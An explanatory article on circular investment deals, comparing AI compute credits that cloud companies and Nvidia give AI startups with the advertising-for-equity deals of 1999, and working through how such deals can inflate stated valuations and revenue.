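# Circular Investment Deals and Company Valuations: AI Compute Today and Internet Advertising in 1999

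## What a circular deal is

A circular deal is one in which a supplier invests in a customer, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's product. That product was often advertising space on popular websites in the late 1990s, and in the 2020s it is mostly computing power for artificial intelligence. Such deals can be lawful and sometimes make business sense, but they can also raise several closely watched financial figures at once, and investors disagree about how informative those figures are in such cases.

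Take a plain case. A cloud company, which rents out computers over the internet, wants a stake in an AI startup. It gets 10% of the shares and pays $1 billion for them: $200 million in cash and $800 million in compute credits, which are prepaid rights to use its machines, stated in dollars at its own published prices. The startup uses up the credits over two years. (These are made-up numbers that happen to divide easily.)

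Four figures can move as a result:

- The startup's stated valuation. A tenth of the company went for $1 billion, so the whole is "worth" $10 billion.
- The cloud company's revenue. As the startup runs its models on the machines, the cloud company may be able to record sales, up to $800 million of them.
- The cloud company's investment gains. If someone later buys shares in the startup at double the price, the stake goes from $1 billion to $2 billion on paper. The cloud company can report the difference as a gain, known as a mark-up, without having sold anything.
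- The cloud company's own market value. Shareholders who see faster sales growth and a rising stake may pay more for its shares.

### How the figures arise

A startup has no daily share price. Its valuation comes from funding rounds, in which it issues new shares and sells them to investors. Divide what an investor paid by the fraction of the company it received and you have the stated valuation, also called post-money because it includes the money that has just come in. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, put €1.3 billion into the French AI developer Mistral for a stake of about 11%, a deal that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists among many others. That works out at roughly €11.8 billion. Nobody paid €11.8 billion for Mistral. ASML paid for a slice, and the division applies its price to every other share. It does the same to any error in the price: at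 11%, each euro by which the payment is overstated adds about nine euros to the valuation. (There is nothing circular about this example, since Mistral has no use for a chip-making machine.)

Cash leaves little room for such an error. With credits, the size of the payment depends on how an hour of computing is valued, and there are at least two possible values besides the cash a buyer would really pay. One is the list price, which the cloud company publishes before discounts. Big AI customers often pay less. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, found that the largest such partnerships gave AI developers discounted access to computing. *FTC report on AI sector illuminates future enforcement*, a note on the study by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, quotes a cloud employee's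 remark that a few large customers were getting "steep discounts" on scarce AI chips.

The other candidate is supply cost, meaning what the cloud company gives up to provide the computing. If the machines would otherwise stand idle, that is little more than electricity and wear. If other customers are waiting for them, it includes the sales the company turns away and can come close to the full market price. One cloud company in the FTC study saw limited risk in building for its AI partner because it could resell the capacity or use it internally. Those other uses also mean that the company gave something up by supplying its partner.

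Suppose the startup in the example could have negotiated a cash price of $500 million for the same computing, and that supplying it costs the cloud company $400 million. The cloud company has then given up $600 million ($400 million to supply the computing and $200 million in cash) for a stake that it carries on its books at $1 billion.

Circular deals also affect revenue, profit and cash differently. Revenue is total sales, profit is what remains after costs, and cash is money received. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending October 25, 2026. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the products, was 74.8%, so what it sold cost about $29 billion to supply. After research, taxes and other items, net profit was $65.3 billion. A sale to a customer who pays in shares adds to revenue and, if the recorded price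 exceeds the cost, to profit, but it brings in no cash. The cloud company in the example has $200 million less cash on the day it signs, and it still has to pay for electricity.

The multiple, a company's market value divided by its annual revenue or profit, links sales to market value. Nvidia's market value was $3.7 trillion on November 18, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). At the latest quarter's pace, Nvidia would take in about $463 billion a year, so investors were paying roughly $8 for each dollar of yearly sales. At the same multiple, the cloud company's $400 million a year of credit sales would correspond to $3.2 billion of market value, more than three times the stated price of the stake.

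That multiplication is a shortcut that can mislead. Investors pay a multiple of sales because they expect the sales to continue and bring in profit. If they know that $400 million of sales comes out of the company's own investment and will stop in two years, they should pay much less for it. They would value it at the full $3.2 billion only if they can't tell it from the rest of the revenue or don't check.

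### Four arrangements that people confuse

People use the word "circular" loosely. Morningstar's *What Are Circular AI Chip Deals, and Should Investors Be Worried?* applies it to any deal in which funds flow back and forth between the parties, a definition that covers contracts with quite different economics and legal standing.

The deal in the example is mostly an *in-kind investment*, because the investor pays for shares with its own product, as internet companies did with advertising space in the 1990s. This can be lawful. Delaware, whose corporate law governs many American companies, lets a board issue shares for cash, property or "any benefit to the corporation", according to the statute's text on FindLaw. The state dropped a narrower list of acceptable payments in 2004. The directors choose the form of payment, so a startup that wants computing more than money can take computing instead.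 These rules don't establish that the computing is worth its list price.

With *tied cash*, the investor pays in money and the startup commits to buy from the investor. By January 2025 Amazon had invested $8 billion in the AI developer Anthropic, which had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud. The FTC staff call this circular spending and concluded that the cloud company is, to a significant extent, investing by providing computing. On that view, tied cash closely resembles paying in credits. At least one company said publicly that different teams had handled its investment and the spending commitment as separate matters. But internal documents suggested to the staff that several of the companies saw the two as linked, and one had listed a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for the partnership.

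Tied cash can also be lawful, and the staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. The effect of tied cash on the figures is harder to see than that of credits. The startup receives actual dollars, so the valuation looks solid. If any price is inflated, it is the price the startup then pays for computing.

In a *vendor loan*, the supplier lends the customer money to buy its product, or guarantees the customer's borrowing from another lender. No shares are involved. Nortel, Lucent and Cisco, which made telecom equipment, lent to young telecom companies this way before the crash of 2001 (Kahn, 2025, *Nvidia’s $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question*). Such lending is legal and common, and car makers do it every day. A loan doesn't set a valuation for the borrower, but it can let the supplier record a sale before finding out whether the customer can pay.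 The broader term "vendor financing" also covers investments in customers.

In a *round-trip sale*, the seller supplies the buyer's money, and the exchange has no purpose other than to create a sale. Kahn gives the example of Global Crossing, a fiber-optic company that bought services from another company while that company agreed to buy exactly the same amount from it, often at the end of a quarter when a sales target was near. Companies may legally make such swaps, but reporting them to shareholders as ordinary sales misleads people about demand, and doing so knowingly can be fraud. Global Crossing went bankrupt, and its executives paid large legal settlements.

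A rough test for telling a round trip from other circular deals is whether the companies would still make the deal if nobody had to publish accounts. The AI startup would still want the computing, because it has models to train, and the cloud company might still want the shares. Companies swapping equal sums at the end of a quarter would have no reason to do so.

### When a figure is distorted

The distortion in a reported figure is the difference between that figure and what it would have been if unrelated parties had agreed on a cash price for every exchange in the deal.

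In the example, unrelated parties would have priced the computing at $500 million, so the whole investment was worth $700 million and the startup's cash-equivalent valuation is $7 billion. The stated valuation was $10 billion, so the distortion is $3 billion. The cloud company's revenue from the deal would be $400 million a year at list price, compared with $250 million at the cash price, though its accountants might not let it use the list price.

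If the startup would have paid the full $800 million in cash for the same computing from the same company, the deal is still circular, but there is no distortion. When AI chips are scarce, the credits could be worth more than list price, because a small customer can't get priority with money alone. In that case, the $10 billion figure is too low. So the fact that a deal is circular does not by itself show that a figure is wrong. Judging the figure requires knowing the price an outsider would have paid, which companies seldom publish.

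This is why informed people disagree about the same contracts. Morningstar's analysts regard the best-known AI chip deals as arm's-length, meaning that each side bargains for itself as strangers would, mainly because the customers would be buying the chips anyway. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, must spend heavily on Nvidia's hardware wherever its money comes from. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues the opposite, describing a cloud company that invests at a valuation "it declares" and collects the money back as computing revenue. Whoever funds an ordinary purchase wants a low bill, but this investor benefits from a large one because it receives the payment as income, and the bill also supports the case for a higher valuation at the next funding round.

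The incentive is real, but "declares" is too strong a word for many rounds. Outside investors who buy the same shares at the same time for cash provide an imperfect check on the price. That check is missing when the supplier is the only investor and pays in credits. Morningstar's argument also has a gap, because whether a customer would have bought anyway bears on how much it buys but is weak evidence of whether the price was right.

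The definition is deliberately limited to repricing the exchanges that took place, and leaves open whether they would have happened without the supplier's help. A startup might pay a fair price for computing that it could not have afforded on its own. The supplier's revenue would be undistorted in the sense used here, but it would disappear if the supplier stopped investing. A useful measure of this dependence is outside revenue, which comes from customers whose money does not originate with the supplier or its partners.

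James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed". If AI spending falters, Nvidia loses chip sales and its stakes in AI companies lose value at the same time. It would face this risk even if every deal were fairly priced.

### Why the question matters now

Osmonbekov reported that Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in the nine months to October 25, 2026, nearly twelve times what it spent in the same months of 2025. Not all of that spending is circular in the strict sense, because not every company Nvidia invests in buys its chips.

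Circular deals have grown partly because spending on data centers has exceeded the builders' own income. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. Someone else has to fund the difference, and a supplier that has spare cash and stands to receive the orders is an obvious candidate.

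The much bigger totals in circulation deserve suspicion. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) sorts the reported sums by how binding they are, and finds that the popular totals of more than $800 billion, or $1.15 trillion, mix items that are binding to very different degrees. Nvidia's plan to put up to $100 billion into OpenAI, the most quoted deal of all, began in September 2025 as a letter of intent, and by February 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was calling it "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026).

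In July 2026, after a run of new AI deals, the yearly cost of insuring Nvidia's debt against default reached a record 0.82% of the amount insured (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the criticism of circular financing "ridiculous".

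## How payment in credits raises a startup's stated valuation

The cloud company in the opening example bought a tenth of a startup for $200 million in cash and $800 million in credits. The usual arithmetic adds those two sums as though they were the same kind of money. To see how much difference that makes, write C for the cash, F for the face value of the credits (what the computing costs at list price) and s for the fraction of the company sold. Then:

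stated valuation = (C + F) / s

Now suppose a dollar of credits is worth only v dollars to the startup, meaning that it would have paid v dollars in cash for the same computing. Counting the credits at that rate gives:

cash-equivalent valuation = (C + vF) / s

The supplier has its own rate. If a dollar of computing at list price costs it k dollars to provide, then what it has given up for the shares is:

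outlay = C + kF

From here on the example uses v = 0.6 and k = 0.4, slightly lower than the sums in the previous section implied. The stated valuation is still $10 billion. The startup would have paid $480 million in cash for the computing, so the cash-equivalent valuation is $6.8 billion, and the stated figure is 47% too high. The cloud company spends $520 million, including $320 million to provide the computing.

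A tenth of $6.8 billion is $680 million, so the cloud company gains $160 million even at the cautious valuation. It would have made the same profit by selling the computing to the startup for $480 million in cash.

The size of the stake affects the error in dollars but not in percent. If credits make up a fraction f of the payment, the stated valuation is 1 / (1 − f(1 − v)) times the cash-equivalent one, and s drops out. The overstatement grows quickly once most of the payment is credits:

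| Credits as share of payment | v = 0.8 | v = 0.6 | v = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 11% | 25% |
| 50% | 11% | 25% | 67% |
| 80% | 19% | 47% | 178% |
| 100% | 25% | 67% | 400% |

The formulas also show how strongly the stated valuation depends on the list price. Suppose the cloud company doubled its list price and then made the same deal, with the same machines for the same tenth of the startup. The face value of the credits would become $1.6 billion, while v would fall to 0.3 and k to 0.2. Because the startup gets the same computing, the outlay would still be $520 million and the cash-equivalent valuation $6.8 billion, but the stated valuation would rise to $18 billion.

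In practice a cloud company can't freely double its list price, because some customers pay it. Cash investors in the same round also limit how far credits can inflate the valuation. If a fund that has done its own research pays $100 million for 1% of the startup on the same day, the $10 billion valuation is about right. The startup has instead undercharged the cloud company, giving it $1 billion of shares for a payment worth $680 million, at the expense of the existing shareholders.

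### What Microsoft charged OpenAI in 2016

Companies seldom publish anything that would let an outsider work out v or k. One exception came from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. The exhibits include internal Microsoft emails about selling OpenAI time on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

In 2016 OpenAI agreed to pay $10 million for Azure services with a list price of $60 million, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*. Brett Tanzer, a Microsoft executive, later wrote that the company had projected a $15 million loss on the deal over three years. So Microsoft expected to spend about $25 million serving OpenAI, or 42% of list price. For this deal, k was therefore about 0.42, close to the 0.4 in the example.

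The emails also give a unit price. For an hour on one GPU, the type of chip that trains AI models, OpenAI paid $0.24 against a list price of $1.15. That is 21% of list, where the totals give 17%. (The $60 million may have included services other than GPU time.)

This was a discount, not a share purchase. OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2016, and Microsoft did not invest its first $1 billion until 2019, followed by another $10 billion in 2023. But the discount is useful here because it lets us compare a cash price with a list price, with no shares in the deal to obscure either.

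Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, described the deal to Musk as a "$50 million compute donation" in an email that the technology news site GeekWire found among the exhibits. That figure was based on list prices, and Microsoft projected that the donation would cost it $15 million. OpenAI was already running its research on Amazon's cloud, under a contract that gave it $50 million in computing for $10 million. At Amazon's rate, $60 million of computing would have cost $12 million, so OpenAI saved about $2 million by moving to Microsoft. That assumes Amazon would have renewed on the same terms, which is doubtful, since Altman complained that Amazon had become difficult about them.

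The Amazon contract limits how high v could have been. If OpenAI could buy a dollar's worth of computing from Amazon for 20 cents, a dollar of Azure credits can't have been worth much more than 20 cents to it. If OpenAI had been an ordinary company and had sold a tenth of itself for $60 million of Azure credits, its stated valuation would have been $600 million and its cash-equivalent valuation about $120 million.

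It would be a mistake to apply a v of 0.2 to today's deals, because both sellers were paying for publicity. In a slide deck from August 2016, Microsoft predicted a "halo effect" for Azure's new GPU service. The value of k also varies. In 2017 Altman asked for a much larger amount, about $300 million at list price. Jason Zander, another Microsoft executive, replied that the deal would cost the company about $150 million, which made it "a non-starter". Even if OpenAI was going to pay nothing, that implies a supply cost of half the list price, and any payment from OpenAI would raise the estimate. One plausible reason for the higher cost is that a small order can fill idle machines, whereas this one called for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips.

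Both estimates are also accounting costs, so they leave out lost sales to other customers. Those lost sales may have been small in 2016 and are probably large now.

Comparable figures for 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The FTC staff saw non-public documents on the largest partnerships, but aggregated or anonymized what they published where necessary to protect trade secrets. The general method of pricing is public. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together have about two-thirds of the market, set individual prices for customers through private discounts and credits. The discounts typically come through what the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) calls committed spend agreements. Kaur's *CMA inquiry group publishes provisional findings of cloud services market investigation* quotes the CMA's definition, under which the customer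 promises to spend a minimum amount over several years and gets a percentage discount.

So v should normally be below 1 for any large AI startup. A startup that accepts $800 million of credits could instead have promised to spend a similar sum in cash and asked for the discount. If the discount would have been 25%, v can't be more than 0.75, however badly the startup needs the machines. The 0.6 in the example is an assumption, and no public evidence shows that it is typical.

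### What lowers the value of a credit

The discount a cash buyer would get is only the starting point, because credits are less flexible than cash. They usually expire. Say the startup would pay 80 cents in cash for each dollar of computing it uses, but expects a quarter of its credits to lapse before it gets to them. Then v is 0.8 × 0.75, which is the 0.6 of the example. (OpenAI had the opposite problem in 2016. Tanzer expected it to get through three years' worth of computing in half the time.)

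Credits beyond what a startup needs are worth very little to it because it generally can't resell them. A startup that can use $500 million of computing might value that amount of credits at close to the going price and the next $300 million at almost nothing. It would have no reason to give up shares for the extra computing alone, but it might do so if the inflated size of the round made it look more successful to recruits and customers.

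Credits also limit what a startup can buy. longform.social describes a customer named Tominaga who learned from Microsoft's fine print that its startup credits don't cover Azure support plans, other companies' branded products or anything from the Azure Marketplace. Microsoft offered him a partial refund of $1,000 in credits, which he turned down. The credits in a billion-dollar partnership come with negotiated terms and may be much less restrictive, but there is the same reason to prefer cash, which can be spent anywhere.

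The cost of lock-in is harder to estimate. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the CMA found that fewer than 1% of customers switch cloud providers or use several at once, and it blamed technical obstacles, fees for moving data out, and discounts. Some customers presumably stay because they are satisfied. But the FTC staff also found exclusivity requirements in the AI partnerships, which can make it harder for a developer to leave. If the startup in the example uses up its credits, then buys computing that would cost $1 billion elsewhere and pays 10% more because moving is too much trouble, it spends an extra $100 million, or 12.5 cents for every dollar of credits it accepted.

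Sometimes the supplier also attaches conditions. Microsoft's 2016 offer originally required OpenAI to "evangelize" Azure. Musk wrote that this made him feel "nauseous", and Altman replied that Microsoft had already agreed to drop it, according to GeekWire. A startup that dislikes such a condition will value the credits at less than the same computing without it.

### When the distortion disappears

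These figures change if computing is scarce. If other buyers would pay list price, the cloud company gives up those sales to supply the startup, so k is close to 1. If the startup can resell hours it doesn't need, they are worth at least what those buyers would pay, so v is close to 1 as well. The outlay rises to $1 billion and the cash-equivalent valuation to $10 billion, so the stated valuation is correct.

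If the waiting buyers would pay only 70% of list price, then v and k both equal 0.7. The supplier no longer gets its shares cheaply, but the cash-equivalent valuation is $7.6 billion and the stated valuation is still 32% too high.

There is decent evidence that computing is scarce. Microsoft is so short of it that it serves Copilot, its own AI assistant, before Azure's customers, according to The Next Web's *Nadella won’t call it a bubble*, which cites a Business Insider report based on Microsoft executives. Outside buyers also take very large blocks of capacity. A separate item on the same page as Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* describes Anthropic buying most of the computing at Colossus, a Tennessee data center that belongs to Musk's AI company, xAI. That supports a high k but is weaker evidence about v, because xAI was selling time on its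 own machines and a startup with credits usually has no right to resell computing time.

A shortage of computing can make credits worth less, because a credit pays for computing but doesn't necessarily reserve any. If the cloud company serves its own products first, a startup with ordinary credits may wait months for computing while the credits get closer to expiring. Priority access can make credits worth more than list price, but it has to be written into the deal, for instance as a guaranteed number of chips from a given date.

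### Cash rounds can mislead too

A 47% overstatement is arguably not unusual in venture capital. *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) examined 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. On average, the reported valuation was 48% above estimated fair value. For 14 companies it was more than double, and 65 had an estimated fair value below $1 billion.

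A startup's stated valuation can be too high even when no credits are involved, because startups issue several kinds of shares. The newest investors usually get preferred shares, which they can exchange for common shares if the company does well. If the company is sold for a low price, they can instead take their money back before the holders of common shares get anything. The stated valuation applies the price of these preferred shares to employees' common shares too, even though those lack the same protection.

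The working-paper version, Gornall and Strebulaev (2017), sets out the method in detail. The authors had lawyers and law students go through the companies' certificates of incorporation, the filings that state what each class of share is entitled to. They then assumed that the newest investors had paid a fair price for their own shares, and worked backwards to the value of everything else. In the simplest case, an investor who pays I at a stated valuation of P gets the larger of two amounts when someone eventually buys the company for X:

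payoff = max{ (I / P) × X, min(I, X) }

The first term is the investor's share of the sale price, and the second is its money back, or the whole sale price if that is less. The model assumes that the company's value moves randomly, with a volatility of 90% a year, and that a sale or stock-market listing happens after four years on average. It then solves for the company value today at which the investor's expected payoff, discounted to the present, equals I. For an imaginary startup that raises $100 million on standard terms at a stated $1 billion, that value is $771 million, so the stated figure is 30% too high. If the new investors are also promised at least their money back in a stock-market listing, the stated figure is 56% too high.

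The main example is Square, a payments company. In October 2014, it sold new shares at $15.46 each. Multiplying that price by all 388 million shares gave a valuation of $6 billion. But the buyers of the new shares would be paid first if the company was sold, and Square had guaranteed them a 20% gain if it went public. The model valued the whole company at $2.2 billion. Square went public 13 months later at $9 a share, which valued it at $2.66 billion before counting the money raised in the offering, and the protected investors received an extra $93 million in shares.

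The exact percentages depend on the model's assumptions. The median overstatement was 37% in the main version and ranged from 23% to 48% under other assumptions. The overstatement also varies widely between companies. Uber, whose latest investors had few special rights, was overvalued by only 12%. The study therefore does not justify cutting every startup's valuation by a third.

A startup's stated valuation can be too high even when the investor pays cash, because it treats every share as if it had the protections attached to the investor's shares. Paying in credits adds a second error, and the two multiply. In the example, the investor paid credits worth $680 million, not $1 billion, which lowers the valuation from $10 billion to $6.8 billion. If the investor's shares also came with protections of average strength, the valuation would fall to roughly $4.6 billion, less than half the stated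 figure.

Both errors can also hide bad news. In August 2008, after several failed launches, SpaceX sold shares at a stated valuation 36% above the previous round's. It promised the buyers twice their money back if the company was sold. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that SpaceX's fair value had dropped by 67%. They don't accuse the company of manipulation, since generous terms may have been the only way to raise money that year. A startup in a similar position today could keep its stated valuation up by accepting more credits.

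### Do later investors anchor on the first price?

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that an inflated valuation influences later investors, because the price set by the cloud company becomes "the floor that subsequent investors anchor to". Anchoring means judging a new number by its distance from one already in view. If an investor thinks the startup in the example has become 50% more valuable since the round, it would offer to buy in at $15 billion when starting from the stated valuation, or $10.2 billion when starting from the cash-equivalent one.

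The same result can come about in a less psychological way. Suppose the next investor does its own analysis and values the startup at $8 billion. That is an 18% gain on $6.8 billion, but everyone will compare it with $10 billion and see a 20% fall. Such a "down round" tends to frighten employees and customers, so the founders have good reason to hold out for $10 billion and to offer SpaceX-style protections to get it.

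*The End of the Foundation Model Era* doesn't test the claim, and at least the "floor" part is not true in general. Carta's *Why VCs aren’t dwelling on the rise in down rounds* reports that 5.2% of new fundings among startups on its platform were down rounds in early 2022, and 18.5% in the third quarter of 2023. The share reached nearly 36% after the 2008 financial crisis and 58% in the dot-com bust, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Downside*. Investors do abandon old prices when the market turns. These numbers probably understate how often they want to, because a startup facing a lower price may put off raising money, offer investors better terms or close. The low rate in good years is weak evidence of anchoring, because most startups that raise money in good years have grown.

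In *Venture Capital Valuation, Partial Adjustment, and Underpricing*, Jindra and Leshchinskii (2015) tested whether companies that went public between 1993 and 2013 had anchored on their last private valuation. They measured underpricing, which is how far a share rises above its offer price on the first day of trading. The median was 20.5% for companies whose value had risen since their last private round and 7.2% for those whose value had fallen.

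That looks like anchoring, since managers already pleased with their gains might not fight for a higher offer price. It could equally arise because banks learn about demand while marketing the shares and only partly adjust the price to good news. The two explanations give different predictions for companies whose offer price rose during the marketing but stayed below the old private valuation. Anchored managers would still feel short-changed and bargain hard, leaving a small jump, whereas partial adjustment would leave a large one. The evidence favored partial adjustment. A stock-market listing involves far more buyers and disclosure than a private funding round, so the result doesn't settle what happens in private, but it does count against the idea that experienced investors and managers can't let go of an old valuation.

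A round paid partly in credits may also affect how much other startups try to raise. *Do portfolio companies learn from their peers?*, a Bank of England working paper by Chahine and Daher, finds that startups observe how much their most successful peers have raised and learn to negotiate larger rounds themselves. The finding is about the amount raised, not the valuation. Still, if a startup announces a $1 billion round and $800 million of it is credits, its rivals may well cite the $1 billion figure to their own investors.

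*The End of the Foundation Model Era* uses Anthropic as its main example. It reports that the company's valuation was $15 billion after Amazon's first investment in September 2023, $18.5 billion in February 2024, $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion that September and $380 billion in February 2026. Amazon was both an investor and a supplier throughout. But anchoring on an early price can't explain much of this rise. If the February 2024 valuation had been 47% too high, and every later investor had carried the error forward in full, the error would account for a factor of about 1.5 in a rise of more than twentyfold.

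## Advertising traded for shares, 1997 to 2000

Media companies traded advertising for shares in startups long before cloud companies did the same with computing power. Internet startups in the late 1990s wanted a lot of advertising because many were trying to win an audience before they had much to sell.

The American television network CBS made several of these deals. In early 1997 it bought its first stake in an internet content company, the sports site SportsLine USA, with advertising and sports coverage. The stake was 22%, according to the announcement on the CBS Sports website. Two years later, Sports Business Daily (1999) described the same deal as 12% for $60 million of on-air promotion. SportsLine had gone public in the meantime, so dilution may explain part of the difference.

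In February 1999 CBS raised its stake in SportsLine from 12.5% to 18% and promised about $100 million more in promotion, according to CNNMoney's *CBS ups SportsLine stake* (1999). CBS got the shares immediately, while the agreement ran to the end of 2006. Other startups made similar deals that year. The last column below shows the valuation each deal implied, calculated by counting the advertising as cash and dividing it by the stake.

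| Startup | Date | Advertising at face value | Stake | Implied valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SportsLine | 1997 | $60 million | 12% or 22% | $500 million or $273 million |
| SportsLine | February 1999 | $100 million | 5.5% more, plus warrants | $1.8 billion |
| Switchboard, a web directory | June 1999 | $135 million | 35% | $386 million |
| Medscape, a health site | July 1999 | $150 million | 35% | $429 million |
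| Big Entertainment, owner of Hollywood.com | 1999 | $105 million | 30% | $350 million |

The $1.8 billion is not a sensible estimate, because the usual division doesn't work when a deal bundles so many things together. CBS also held warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a set price, and they could have taken its stake above 27%. SportsLine got five more years' use of the CBS name.

The deals involved little cash. The exception was iWon.com, a web portal in which CBS took a majority stake for $70 million of advertising time and $30 million in cash, according to E-Commerce Times' *CBS Takes First Majority Stake In Web Portal*. Together, the iWon deal and the deals in the table involved $620 million of advertising. Tech Monitor described the strategy as taking a stake in a sought-after company with "virtually nothing up front" and profiting when it went public.

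For a while this worked very well. Internet News' *CBS Plans More Internet Investments* (1999) reported that MarketWatch.com, a financial news site partly owned by CBS, reached $130 a share after going public in January 1999. Medscape had already filed to go public when CBS invested. In April CBS agreed to take 35% of a new venture that would own only the Hollywood.com website, in exchange for $100 million of promotion. The final deal instead gave it 30% of the parent company, three board seats and warrants for another 5%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CBS to Get 30% Stake in Web Site Operator*.

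SportsLine came to regret the terms of its deal with CBS. It owed CBS $20 million worth of stock every year, so as its share price fell, it had to give up a larger part of the company with each payment. CBS's stake eventually reached 40%.

Meanwhile, SportsLine had itself started accepting shares as payment for promotion. It agreed to feature theglobe.com, a community site, in exchange for at least $5 million of theglobe.com's stock, or about 3% of the company, according to Internet News' *CBS Sportsline Covers theglobe.com*.

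### Was the advertising worth its face value?

The announced sums are totals, with no price per commercial, so they don't show whether CBS charged list price. But there are reasons to think it gave up much less than $620 million.

Some of what CBS supplied was not advertising time and did not displace a paying advertiser. CNNMoney's *CBS invests in Medscape* (1999) reported that the $150 million covered a license to use the CBS trademark as well as commercials, and a license costs its owner almost nothing to grant. CBS also agreed to feature SportsLine in its own advertising for CBS Sports, which it would presumably have run anyway.

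Ordinary commercials are harder to judge. A broadcaster would have sold a slot during a popular game to another advertiser, but might not have sold one late at night. Without knowing which slots the startups got, nobody can say how much of the airtime would otherwise have gone unsold.

The startups also probably would not have bought this much advertising with cash. Medscape had raised $32 million from private investors since 1997, according to E-Commerce Times' *CBS Acquires Stake In Medscape, Plans Healthcare Launch*. The CBS package came to more than $21 million a year for seven years. A stock-market listing would have brought in more cash, but a company of Medscape's size would probably have chosen a smaller campaign if it were paying cash. The last few million dollars of airtime each year were therefore probably worth less to Medscape than their price.

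Then there is the delay. Seven years of advertising is worth less than the same amount today, even at fair prices. If CBS delivers advertising with a face value of F in equal yearly amounts over n years, and money could earn a return of r a year elsewhere, then:

present value = (F / n) × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

Discounted at 10% a year, Medscape's $150 million of advertising has a present value of $104 million. This lowers the implied valuation from $429 million to $298 million, before any reduction for the quality of the airtime. Compute credits spread over many years would need the same adjustment, though most of the examples so far have been short enough to ignore it.

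### News Corporation and WebMD

The largest of these deals came in December 1999. News Corporation, the media group that owned the Fox network, took 10.8% of Healtheon/WebMD, a health information company, in what both sides presented as a $1 billion partnership. E-Commerce Times listed what News Corporation would provide:

- $700 million of "branding services" over ten years. Ginty (1999), in *News Corp., Healtheon/WebMD Target Global Health Market*, gives the split as $400 million in the United States and $300 million abroad.
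- $100 million in cash for WebMD shares.
- $100 million in cash for an international joint venture.
- $62.5 million for the right to syndicate WebMD's daily broadcasts.
- Half of the Health Network, a cable channel, and all of its website.

Dividing $1 billion by 10.8% gives a valuation of about $9.3 billion, but much of the $1 billion was not a payment for shares. The $62.5 million was for programming. News Corporation was to own half of the joint venture, which was to receive the $300 million of foreign advertising and the $100 million in cash. According to the contract text on FindLaw, News Corporation's Fox subsidiary paid for its stake with, among other things, $100 million, half-interests in two health businesses and $400 million of branding services.

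Only the cash part of the deal is easy to value. Tech Monitor reported that News Corporation paid $50 a share, and at that price $100 million buys exactly the two million common shares in the contract. In effect, News Corporation exchanged the advertising and the half-interests for a separate block of preferred shares.

WebMD was already publicly traded, so investors set its value every day and the parties to the deal couldn't set a new one themselves. As in a funding round with cash investors, if the advertising was overpriced, existing shareholders bore the loss. The same was true of SportsLine in 1999. The announcement of a $1 billion partnership might still have impressed investors enough to move the share price.

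Before it merged with Healtheon, WebMD made a deal that offered a better check on its share price. In May 1999 Microsoft (1999) announced that it was investing $250 million in WebMD and would also supply advertising, subscriptions and joint marketing worth about $300 million over five years. Other companies invested a combined $150 million in equity at the same time. If they paid cash for similar shares, the price they paid didn't depend on how anyone valued Microsoft's advertising.

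The News Corporation alliance did not last. Internet News' *WebMD, News Corp. Seek Second Opinion* reports that under revised terms, News Corporation gave up its half of the joint venture and no longer had to provide the $300 million of foreign advertising or the $100 million of capital. WebMD returned its half of the Health Network and had fewer shares outstanding as a result. Clinica's *$1 billion WebMD partnership unravels* reports that WebMD also took a $275 million non-cash charge.

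WebMD had already canceled a similar $220 million contract with the chemical company DuPont, saying it couldn't make money on such alliances. This is some evidence that advertising at face value was a poor bargain for the company receiving it, but WebMD was cutting back by then and may have judged the deals more harshly than it would have in 1999.

### Paying Amazon in shares

CBS invested in startups and paid with advertising. Amazon, then mainly an online shop, sold advertising to startups and let them pay in shares. In both kinds of deal, the startup got advertising and CBS or Amazon got shares. But Amazon's deals started with a sale, so the shares it received were plainly revenue.

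In the fall of 1999, Amazon began signing agreements with companies it called strategic partners, including the online pharmacy drugstore.com, the furniture seller living.com and the audiobook company Audible. Amazon gave them advertising placements, customer referrals and their own sections on its site. With its results for the fourth quarter of 1999, Amazon (2000) announced that six such partnerships represented more than $500 million in revenue commitments over five years.

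Amazon's *Form 10-K* for 2000, its annual report to regulators, explains how the company accounted for shares it received as payment. Amazon generally valued a listed partner's shares at the market price on the day of the agreement, with a reduction if it couldn't freely sell them. For unlisted partners, it estimated the value, sometimes with an outside appraisal. It subtracted any cash it had paid for the shares and recorded the rest as unearned revenue, meaning payment for services it still had to provide. It then moved that sum into revenue over the life of the contract, generally one to three years.

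Later changes in the share price generally made no difference to revenue. Suppose a partner handed over shares worth $30 million for three years of placement, and they lost 90% of their value in the first year. Amazon would still report $10 million of revenue in the second year and again in the third. The loss would appear elsewhere in the accounts, under investments. (The rules that allowed this come up later.)

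In 2000 Amazon recorded $167 million of service revenue, mostly from these partnerships, against $9 million in 1999. Partners had paid $88 million in cash, $73 million in shares of listed companies and $6 million in shares of unlisted ones, so shares made up 47% of the total. The cash included $29 million for toys that Amazon sold at cost to Toysrus.com, the toy chain's website. Without those sales, shares made up 57%.

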